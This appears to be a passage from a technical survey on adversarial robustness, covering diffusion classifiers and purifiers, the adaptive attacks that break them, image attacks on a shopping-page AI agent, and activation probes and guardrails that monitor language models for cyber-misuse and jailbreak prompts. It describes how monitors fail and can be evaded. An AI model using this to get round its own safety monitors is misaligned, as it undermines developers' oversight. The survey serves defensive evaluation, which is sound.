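Classification with image likelihoods depends only on differences between classes, such as log p(x | cat) − log p(x | dog). A bias towards simple images raises both terms and largely cancels, so a model that is poor at judging familiarity may still classify well. Such a model might also be more robust if it has to account for the whole image, whereas an ordinary classifier can rely on any small detail that separates the classes.

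In 2019, Lukas Schott and his co-authors used image likelihoods to classify MNIST digits, in a method called analysis by synthesis. They trained one variational autoencoder for each digit. To label an image, the method searches each autoencoder for the code that best reproduces the image, then compares the ten results. They tested it with gradient-based, query-based and transfer attacks, plus one designed for this model. Accuracy stayed at about 80% under ℓ2 perturbations of up to 1.5, but fell below 10% under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3. The method is slow because it searches for a code for every class.

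Ethan Fetaya and his co-authors found that generative classifiers could be robust on MNIST but lost that robustness completely on the photographs in CIFAR-10. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences, including another generative classifier.

Will Grathwohl and his co-authors introduced joint energy-based models in 2019. These models use a single ordinary network and treat each logit as the logarithm of an unnormalised joint density for the image and its class, which makes the energy score a measure of the image's density. Training is slow and often unstable because it generates images at every step, but labelling an image can take just one run of the network. The model reached 92.9% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and withstood PGD better than an ordinary classifier. Those tests came before AutoAttack, so they are weak evidence by current standards.

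Diffusion classifiers are the strongest version so far. They add noise to the image, use a diffusion model to remove it once for each possible class, and choose the class that gives the smallest error. In 2023, Huanran Chen and co-authors reported 75.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, under attacks adapted to the method. This accuracy is about the same as that of the best adversarially trained network. However, they tested only 512 images, which leaves a margin of error of almost four percentage points, and RobustBench's rules exclude the classifier because it uses random noise.

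The amount of computation is the main obstacle. Classifying one small image by comparing ten classes at 1,000 noise levels takes 10,000 runs of the diffusion model, and the same procedure with ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take a million. Using fewer noise levels or sharing work between classes reduces the computation, but an adversarially trained network needs only one run.

Some researchers therefore use diffusion models to build faster classifiers. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trains small classifiers on a diffusion model's internal features. This gives some robustness with little compute, but less than the best adversarial training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses both the features and generated images to guide adversarial training, which improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet without slowing the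 finished classifier.

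## Diffusion purification: cleaning the input before classification

A diffusion model can protect an ordinary classifier by cleaning each image before classification. This doesn't require retraining the classifier or choosing an attack to train against. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, the best-known purifier.

### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

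Two forerunners of diffusion purification appeared at ICLR 2018. PixelDefend went through the image one pixel value at a time and used the density model PixelCNN to replace each value with the most probable one within a small distance of it. If an attacker had raised a value from 100 to 108, and PixelCNN assigned 100 the highest probability in that range, PixelDefend changed it back to 100.

Defense-GAN used a generative adversarial network, in which a generator G turns a short random code z into an image. For each input x, the defence searched for the code that minimised

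‖G(z) − x‖²

and classified G(z) instead of x. The generator had learned to produce only normal-looking images, so the attacker's changes were supposed to disappear.

In their 2018 re-test, Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce PixelDefend's accuracy to 9% and Defense-GAN's to 55%. Limiting inputs to what a generator can produce does not make them safe, because the classifier mislabels some of those images. Nie and colleagues later tested a search like Defense-GAN's, with a stronger generator, on a classifier that detected glasses in photographs of faces. Accuracy under attack was 10.8%.

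### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually buries an image in Gaussian noise. At time t, which runs from 0 to 1, the noisy image is

x(t) = √α(t) × x + √(1 − α(t)) × noise,

where α(t) falls from 1 to almost 0. A network learns to estimate the noise at every t. The reverse process removes this noise in many small steps, adding a little fresh noise at each one.

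DiffPure uses only the part of this process near the original image:

1. Add noise to the input up to a chosen time t*, such as 0.1 for CIFAR-10 or 0.15 for ImageNet.
2. Run the reverse process from t* back to 0.
3. Classify the result.

With the usual noise schedule, α is about 0.90 at t* = 0.1. Relative to the image, the noise has a standard deviation of about 43 brightness levels, while an attacker with the usual CIFAR-10 budget can change each value by at most eight levels. The noise is much larger than the attacker's change to any single value, and the reverse process fills in detail typical of the training images.

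Over the whole image, however, the attacker's change can reach a Euclidean length of 1.74, about ten times the noise's standard deviation of 0.17 on a 0-to-1 scale. Randomized smoothing with 100,000 noisy copies can certify only up to 3.8 standard deviations, so DiffPure's robustness to changes this large has to be measured with attacks.

### How much noise to add

If t* is too small, the attacker's change survives the noise. If it is too large, the object disappears and the reverse process may draw a different one. Nie and colleagues prove two results about this trade-off. The first is that the distributions of noisy clean images and noisy attacked images grow more alike as t increases. The second limits how far the purified image x̂ can be from the original x. With high probability,

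‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖attack‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) × C₁ + γ × C₂,

where γ grows with t*, and C₁ and C₂ are constants.

The last two terms describe the damage from purification itself. The first term does not shrink as t* grows, so the bound is lowest at t* = 0, where the purifier does nothing. The theorem therefore supports the warning against too much noise but does not prove that purification removes any of the attack. For CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.1, with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, the second term alone is about 27, while the largest permitted attack has length 3.5.

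Lee and Kim (2023) measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* by varying the noise level t*. Clean accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased, while robust accuracy rose until t* was about 0.2, then fell. In one comparison, robust accuracy was 44.8% at t* = 0.1 and 50.4% at t* = 0.2.

### From 71% to 47%

Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure reached a robust accuracy of 70.6% on CIFAR-10 and 40.9% on ImageNet under AutoAttack, each measured on 512 images. The best adversarially trained networks with the same architectures in their comparison reached 65.2% and 37.9%. DiffPure also seemed to resist kinds of attack that adversarial training had not covered.

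These scores depended on the attacker having good gradients. *DiffAttack* (2023) names three obstacles to attacking a diffusion purifier: vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness. Ordinary backpropagation stores the activations from every step of the reverse process, which soon fills a graphics card's memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which avoids this storage by solving a second equation for the gradient. The resulting gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on a numerical solver. They checked the method on a one-dimensional example with a known gradient, which reveals little about its accuracy in an image model.

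Lee and Kim replaced the purifier with a version that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, but only for the gradient calculation. This version is small enough for ordinary backpropagation. The table shows how much DiffPure's results on CIFAR-10 vary with the attack, with a budget of 8/255 and the same classifier architecture throughout. The last row comes from a 2026 test.

| Attack | Gradient through the purifier | Robust accuracy |
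|---|---|---|
| BPDA | purifier skipped | 81% |
| PGD | adjoint method | 74% |
| AutoAttack | adjoint method | 71% |
| AutoAttack | fewer steps | 64% |
| PGD | fewer steps | 47% |
| Auto-PGD | exact | 43% |

With a larger classifier on CIFAR-10, DiffPure's accuracy under attack was first reported as 71.3%. Lee and Kim later measured 51.1%, and *ADBM* (2024), which introduces a newer purifier, reports 45.8%. On ImageNet, Lee and Kim lowered DiffPure's accuracy only to 38.7%, but they used 20 attack steps, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10.

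The better attack also changed two conclusions about design. Nie and colleagues had found that DiffPure made an adversarially trained classifier more robust, but Lee and Kim found that it lowered such a classifier's accuracy under attack from 69.0% to 58.2%. Another purifier, GDMP, steers the reverse process to keep the result close to the input. With one measure of closeness, this raised clean accuracy from 87.7% to 93.8% but cut robust accuracy from 38.4% to 6.9%, presumably because an image closer to the attacked input keeps more of the attack. BPDA had shown almost no difference between the two versions.

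### Exact gradients within limited memory

*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, May 2026) removed the need for approximate gradients. Its attack, MEFA, runs the purifier forward and saves only each step's image and random noise, in memory outside the graphics card. It then works backwards, recomputing one step at a time and multiplying the steps' derivatives together. Memory use on the card stays constant however many steps the purifier takes, but computing time roughly doubles.

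On 510 CIFAR-10 images, DiffPure had 42.8% accuracy under Auto-PGD and 41.8% under plain PGD. On 100 ImageNet images, it had 22% accuracy with the classifier for which Nie and colleagues had reported 40.9%, and 34% with a wider classifier. The ImageNet figures have a margin of error of eight or nine points, but the narrower classifier's drop from 40.9% to 22% is well beyond that.

DiffPure did much better on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 budget of 0.5, where its accuracy under attack was 77.7%. This budget limits the perturbation to less than a third of the Euclidean distance possible with an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255, so the noise that DiffPure adds masks more of the perturbation.

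MEFA also exposed the weakness of a purifier that takes 1,500 small steps towards low-energy images. Its accuracy was 49.8% under BPDA and 6.1% under the exact attack. Du and colleagues first had to retrain this model with smooth activation functions, because the attack needs second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in the original. The original model still scored 53.5% in their tests, probably because its gradients are unusable and not because it is robust.

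Purification also requires a diffusion model trained on suitable images. When Du and colleagues used a model trained on photographs of food to clean CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 82.8% without an attack and 7.7% with one. This requirement is a weakness in systems that receive out-of-distribution inputs. The purifier may make those inputs look more like its own training images, but it does not flag them as unusual, and the classifier still assigns them a known class.

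### How many draws count as a success

A random purifier can lead to a correct classification of an attacked image on one run and an incorrect one on the next. Suppose the classification is correct on 70% of runs. A test that uses one run will then count the image as correct 70% of the time. If the attacker can submit the image 20 times and needs only one error, the attack succeeds 99.9% of the time. If the system instead takes a majority vote over 50 runs, it classifies the image correctly more than 99% of the time. Each of these measures is reasonable for some system, but their results are not comparable.

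Du and colleagues save the attacked images and classify each one from the average of 50 purified copies. In three trials on the same 60 images, accuracy ranged from 48% to 58% with one copy and from 55% to 58% with 50. Averaging can also show that an attack was weaker than it seemed. DiffAttack had reported an accuracy of 46.9% for DiffPure, but when Du and colleagues repeated the attack and scored its images with 50 copies, accuracy was 61.6%.

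### Newer purifiers

Lee and Kim proposed their own purifier, which cleans the image eight times, with little noise in the early rounds and more in the last two, and takes a vote over ten such runs. Under their attack, it reached 55.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 42.2% on ImageNet. Adversarially trained networks of the same size reached 66% in their CIFAR-10 test. On ImageNet, the purifier beat the adversarially trained networks they tested, although the best such networks now score about 62%.

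Lee and Kim tested this purifier with the attack they had used on DiffPure, not one designed for it. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports an accuracy of around 20% in a small test with a larger budget of 8/255.

*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a network that hides some patches of an image and reconstructs them from the rest. Small adversarial changes badly disrupt how this network relates the patches to one another, which worsens the reconstruction. The purifier adjusts the input to restore those relationships. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on four datasets. But the method includes an optimization loop, which can mask gradients, so these results need to be tested independently.

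Keeping the choice of purifier secret may not help much. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built attacks on one fast diffusion purifier and tried them on eight others, including DiffPure, JPEG compression and simple filters. The attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average at a perturbation budget of 4/255. The attacker had no access to the target purifiers but did have the classifier, which was the same in every test. A system that switches at random between purifiers would have the same problem, because one altered image can get past many of them.

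### Compression with realistic reconstruction

Image compression can also purify an input, since it discards fine detail and some of the attacker's change with it, and it needs less computation than diffusion. JPEG compression alone gives almost no protection against an informed attacker. In Räber and colleagues' test on ImageNet, it left the classifier with 0.3% accuracy at a perturbation size of 4/255.

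They then tried learned compressors, which use neural networks to encode and rebuild the image. Some are designed to produce realistic images, so if they discard the texture of leaves, they generate a new texture that looks like leaves. One model, CRDR, has a realism setting, so they could compare two versions of the same defence. The table gives accuracy on 5,000 images under PGD at 4/255.

| Attack steps | Low realism | High realism |
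|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.1% | 62.0% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% |

Part of the advantage of high realism comes from better clean accuracy. But realism also seems to help beyond that, since after 400 steps the realistic version kept 31% of its clean accuracy and the other version kept 17%. Räber and colleagues conclude that gradient masking does not explain the difference, because the error surface was about equally rough for both versions. However, both surfaces were about six times rougher than that of the classifier alone, so both versions may still mask gradients to some extent.

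Gradient masking made another compressor in the study look robust. It kept 78.9% accuracy after 400 steps of PGD. Replacing its gradients with random numbers left that accuracy unchanged, so the attack had been getting no useful information from them. A second network, trained to imitate the compressor, gave the attacker usable gradients, and accuracy fell to 1%.

Räber and colleagues compare CRDR favourably with diffusion purifiers, but they use CRDR's accuracy after ten attack steps. After 400 steps its accuracy is 19.2%, close to the 22% that DiffPure kept under MEFA at the same budget. Both are far below what adversarial training achieves on ImageNet.

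### Web pages read by AI agents

Purification may be more attractive for large models that are hard to retrain. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested it in November 2026 on an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads images and text. The agent looked at a shopping page with five products and had to choose the one requested. The attacker tried to make it choose a particular wrong product by changing that product's photo by up to 64/255 per colour value, which is enough to be visible. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 43 of 60 pages.

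One attacker knew the model and the task but not the purifier. A second also knew the purifier and computed gradients through it on the page under attack. The main diffusion purifier, called divide-and-conquer, adds more noise to the regions that most strongly activate the model and less elsewhere. The table gives the agent's accuracy on the 60 pages and the number of points by which each defence lowered accuracy on unaltered pages.

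| Defence | Cost without an attack | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker who knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion, same noise everywhere | 4.0 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Divide-and-conquer | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Divide-and-conquer, more noise | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |

Only the last version kept nearly the same accuracy when the attacker knew about it. Because the test used only 60 pages, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 90%, and the standard version's from 45% to 70%. Lin and colleagues treat the diffusion figures as upper limits. When they ran the attack three times as long on 20 pages and added a restart, accuracy with the same noise everywhere fell from 95% to 80%. They did not run this check on the version with more noise, so its 80.8% may be too high.

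The amount of noise mattered more than where the purifier added it. When the attacker didn't know about the purifier and the noise level t* was the same across the image, accuracy was 27% at t* = 0.025, 52% at 0.1 and 88% at 0.3. At 0.4 it fell to 82%, and the purifier also lowered accuracy on unaltered pages by 15.5 points. A purifier that estimated the right noise level for each image did worse than a fixed level that lowered accuracy on unaltered pages by the same amount, because it failed to detect that the altered photos were abnormal.

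Lin and colleagues also found that purifiers built for small photographs can ruin text. Shrinking each image to the diffusion model's usual 256 × 256 pixels lowered scores on questions about text in photographs by 35.7 points, while purifying overlapping tiles at full resolution lowered them by 4.0 points.

### Cost per image

The times below come from three different graphics cards, so only large differences are meaningful.

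| Purifier | Input | Time per run | Graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, t* = 0.1 | CIFAR-10 image | 10.6 seconds | V100 |
| DiffPure, t* = 0.15 | ImageNet image | 17.1 seconds | V100 |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | ImageNet image | over 36 seconds | RTX 3090 |
| CRDR compression | ImageNet image | 0.015 seconds | RTX 3090 |
| Divide-and-conquer, 200 steps | shopping page | 45.6 seconds | H100 |
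| Divide-and-conquer, 4 steps | shopping page | 1.05 seconds | H100 |

The DiffPure times include the classifier, which takes about 0.06 seconds by itself. On shopping pages, the four-step version of divide-and-conquer was about as accurate as the 200-step version against an attacker unaware of the defence, so much of the computation in older purifiers may be unnecessary. Fewer steps also make the purifier easier to attack, because the attacker must compute gradients through each step. Attacking DiffPure with MEFA takes about 18 minutes per CIFAR-10 image, and the approximation with fewer steps takes about four.

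## Probes on the activations of language models

A probe is a small classifier that reads activations the protected model has already produced, so it adds almost no computation. Purifying one image, by contrast, can take hundreds of runs of a diffusion model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The work informed the probes now running in public versions of Gemini, the company's main language model, but the published error rates come from test sets, not live use.

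Such requests are hard to detect because they resemble legitimate ones, like a student's question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked or a programmer's request for a review of code that contains security flaws.

### From activations to an alarm

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of activations for each token at every layer. Kramár and colleagues used the activations from a layer halfway through the model. If x₁, …, xₙ are these lists for a prompt of n tokens, the simplest probe gives each token the score sⱼ = w · xⱼ, a weighted sum of its activations. It then pools the scores by averaging them and raises an alarm if

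σ( (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n + b ) > τ.

Here σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, and τ is the threshold. Training fits the weights w and the constant b to prompts labelled harmful or harmless, and leaves the language model unchanged. Larger probes pass each token's activations through a small network before scoring them. Unlike the Mahalanobis detector, a probe is trained on examples of the inputs it should detect.

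The usual alternative to a probe is a prompted classifier, a second language model instructed to judge whether a request is harmful. If the classifier is as large as the model it protects, it can double the cost of each request. A linear probe that reads 5,120 activations needs 5,120 multiplications per token, while a language model with 8 billion weights needs about 8 billion. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a prompted classifier.

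### From short prompts to long ones

The training set was small, with 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 ordinary short prompts and 41 harmful conversations. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data. The test prompts came from different sources than the training prompts. Some were long, averaging more than 900,000 tokens, most of them computer code.

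Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens fails when a short harmful request appears in a very long prompt. Suppose that the 50 tokens of a harmful request score 4 each, all other tokens score −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the average is above 0. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 1.5, so the probe raises an alarm. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1, so it does not.

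An attention probe gives more weight to tokens that seem relevant, but in a long enough prompt the ordinary tokens still outweigh the harmful ones. If each harmful token counts 148 times as much as an ordinary one, the score is nearly 4 in the short prompt and −0.96 in the long one.

Taking the highest token score avoids the dilution. The MultiMax probe takes the highest score under each of several sets of weights and adds up the results. However, a single stray token can then cause a false alarm. If one in a million ordinary tokens scored above the threshold, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would set off the alarm about 59% of the time.

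Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise design, which computes an attention-weighted average of the token scores over every run of ten tokens and takes the highest average. With equal weights, a single token scoring 4 among nine scoring −1 gives an average of −0.5, which is below the threshold, while ten harmful tokens in a row scoring 4 each still give an average of 4.

| Monitor | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
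|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

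Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but made training 22 times as expensive because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, tried about 2,500 designs. It independently arrived at taking the maximum, and its best probe did about as well as the selected one.

Kramár and colleagues compared monitors by a weighted average of their error rates from nine test sets, with by far the most weight on false alarms for ordinary prompts. The selected probe scored 2.6%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.0% and the linear probe 6.2%. The paper reports a weight of 5 for missed attacks and 50 for those false alarms, but the published scores fit a weight of 2 for missed attacks. With a weight of 5, the selected probe would score about 4.2% and Flash about 3.1%, so the probe would be further behind.

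Most of that gap comes from attacks that the language model detects and the probe misses, including conversations that become harmful only after several turns. The probe missed 26% of these conversations, and Flash missed 14%. The training set had only 41 of them, so more examples might help. Pooling may also be part of the cause, because a ten-token window cannot combine evidence from different turns, except where the activations already reflect the earlier text.

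Flash wrongly flagged 20% of harmless conversations about security, compared with 11% for the probe. All the published rates for these conversations are multiples of 1/61, so the test set probably contained 61 of them, which would make the difference five conversations.

### How often an alarm is right

If one request in 1,000 is harmful and a detector catches 95% of harmful requests but wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, only about 2% of the requests it flags are harmful. Out of 100,000 requests, it flags 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 4,995 harmless ones.

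At the selected probe's error rates on short prompts, 0.7% false positives and 8.6% misses, about 12% of its alarms would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. This is why Kramár and colleagues put so much weight on false alarms.

False alarms accumulate when a probe checks an agent at many steps of a long task. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% false positive rate per check gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent checks, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. A high AUROC does not guarantee that a probe will catch harmful cases at a usable threshold. In one of Gao's tests, on an agent reading text that contained malicious instructions, a probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 harmful cases at the threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms.

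Setting a strict threshold also takes a lot of harmless data. Suppose a developer sets it at the highest score among m independent harmless examples. The actual false positive rate exceeds 5% only if all m examples miss the top 5% of scores, which happens with probability 0.95ᵐ. To be 95% sure that the rate is at most 5%, the developer needs at least 59 examples. To be equally sure that it is at most 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000.

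### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A cascade runs a probe, which takes little compute, on every request and a prompted classifier, which takes more, on a few. The system accepts a request if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper threshold, and otherwise sends it to the classifier.

Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade, in which a probe is combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash and only some requests are sent to Flash, had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of Flash's cost. Combining them can help because each corrects some of the other's mistakes. Beyond a certain point, sending more requests to Flash made the results worse. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence that the cascade is more accurate is weaker than the evidence that it costs less.

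The paper's main text gives the share of requests sent to Flash as 8%, but an appendix gives it as about 3%. If every request cost the same to check, sending 8% to Flash would cost a twelfth as much as sending them all, not a fiftieth. The 3% figure fits better, unless the uncertain requests were much shorter than average.

### Probes with a memory

Newer probes carry information from one token to the next. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) describes one built for Beam, a large language model from Reflection AI. At each token, the probe reduces 5,120 activations to 64 features and uses them to update a running state of 128 numbers, from which it computes a score. The probe has about 350,000 weights. According to the paper, Anthropic's probes take a rolling average of linear scores, while OpenAI's use attention that gradually discounts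 older tokens.

The probe was trained on more than a million labelled passages from agents' work sessions so that it would learn where in a session the harm occurs. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages in the test. Kimi K3, a language model reading the same text, caught 72.7%, and a probe without memory caught 83.3%.

The probe's lead over Kimi K3 is smaller than it looks, partly because the probe also flagged more harmless passages (10.8% compared with 7.2%). For whole sessions, the two were almost equal, at 94.1% and 92.6%. An automated judge had labelled both the training and the test passages, so the probe could learn that judge's labelling patterns, while Kimi K3 was given only a written policy.

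Language models still did better than the probe when false alarms had to be rare. On 3,217 harmless programming sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%, although Kimi K3 judged whole sessions while the probe scored every token. At low false positive rates, the prompted classifiers were also better at telling isolated harmful requests from harmless ones.

The probe's advantage is that it can run all the time. With 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced Beam's output by 4.8% when it ran on the model's four graphics cards, and by 0.6% when it ran on a separate fifth card.

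### Prompts from unfamiliar sources

A probe can score well by learning superficial patterns in its training data. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, cite earlier probes that were more than 98% accurate on in-distribution data but had learned trigger words and typical phrasing, and did not generalise. David and Fomin tested a simple remedy on three open models. Their method adds a short instruction after the user's message to classify the message as malicious or benign, and the probe reads the model's activations at the end of that instruction. The instruction is then removed, so the model's reply to the user stays the same.

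For each test, they trained the probe on all but one of their datasets and tested it on the one left out. The instruction raised the average AUROC by 0.038 on Llama, 0.032 on Gemma and 0.006 on Qwen, where the probe already had little room to improve. Asking the model to sort messages into meaningless classes "A" and "B" worked almost as well, so the gain comes mainly from asking for a classification. On Llama, adding an unrelated fact made no difference.

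Adding an instruction also helped probes that pool over many tokens, in 110 of 120 combinations of model, probe and instruction. On Gemma, the instruction seems to make harmful prompts from different sources differ from harmless ones in the same direction in latent space. A direction learned from some sources separated another source's harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.74 without the instruction and 0.93 with it. The tests covered only single messages, so they don't show whether the instruction would help with long conversations.

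Another approach is to detect prompts that are unlike the training data. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, as a guardrail that labels prompts safe or unsafe. They averaged its features over the tokens of each prompt and measured the Mahalanobis distance from this average to the nearer class mean. The guardrail treats a prompt as new if this distance is greater than it is for 99% of the training prompts.

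The test used 1,050 prompts made with ten known jailbreak methods and 954 ordinary prompts, both safe and unsafe. The distance caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. It did better than the energy score, a likelihood ratio and an ensemble. However, training had also used 17,176 prompts of the same general kind as these jailbreaks to push unusual inputs away from ordinary ones, much as Outlier Exposure does for images. The ordinary training prompts were under 100 characters long, so the distance might also flag harmless prompts just for being long.

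The 96.8% figure also depends on a test in which more than half the prompts were attacks. It implies about 33 false alarms among the 954 ordinary prompts, a rate of 3.5%. At that rate, if one prompt in 1,000 were a new kind of attack, fewer than 3% of the alarms would be correct.

AdaptiveGuard retrains itself on the prompts it flags. In tests, it typically needed only two updates to reach its best performance against a new kind of attack, but Yang and colleagues updated it only on attacks it had correctly flagged. In real use, most flagged prompts would probably be harmless, and someone would have to sort them before each update.

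### What carries over from images

A probe has the same basic design as one of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested in 2017, a second network that reads an image classifier's inner layers. Both depend on the model's features, so if harmful and harmless requests overlap in latent space, no threshold on the probe's score can separate them. Early probes failed on long prompts much as the deepfake detector failed on a larger image collection, because the scores no longer fitted a rule learned on narrower data. Attackers who adapt to a probe can evade it, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of such attacks.

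Text has no comparable measure to the perturbation budget used for images. A change of 8/255 per colour value almost always leaves a cat looking like a cat, but adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and a complete rewrite can preserve it. Robust accuracy at a fixed ε and certificates within a radius therefore have no direct equivalent for harmful requests.

Image detectors look for altered or unfamiliar inputs, but probes also have to detect harmful requests written in ordinary text that the model interprets correctly. Such a request may not have an unusual position in latent space or produce an unstable prediction. The probe has to classify the request by its meaning, and people may disagree about where legitimate security work ends. AdaptiveGuard uses distance only to find new kinds of prompt, and a classifier trained on labelled examples determines whether they are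 harmful.
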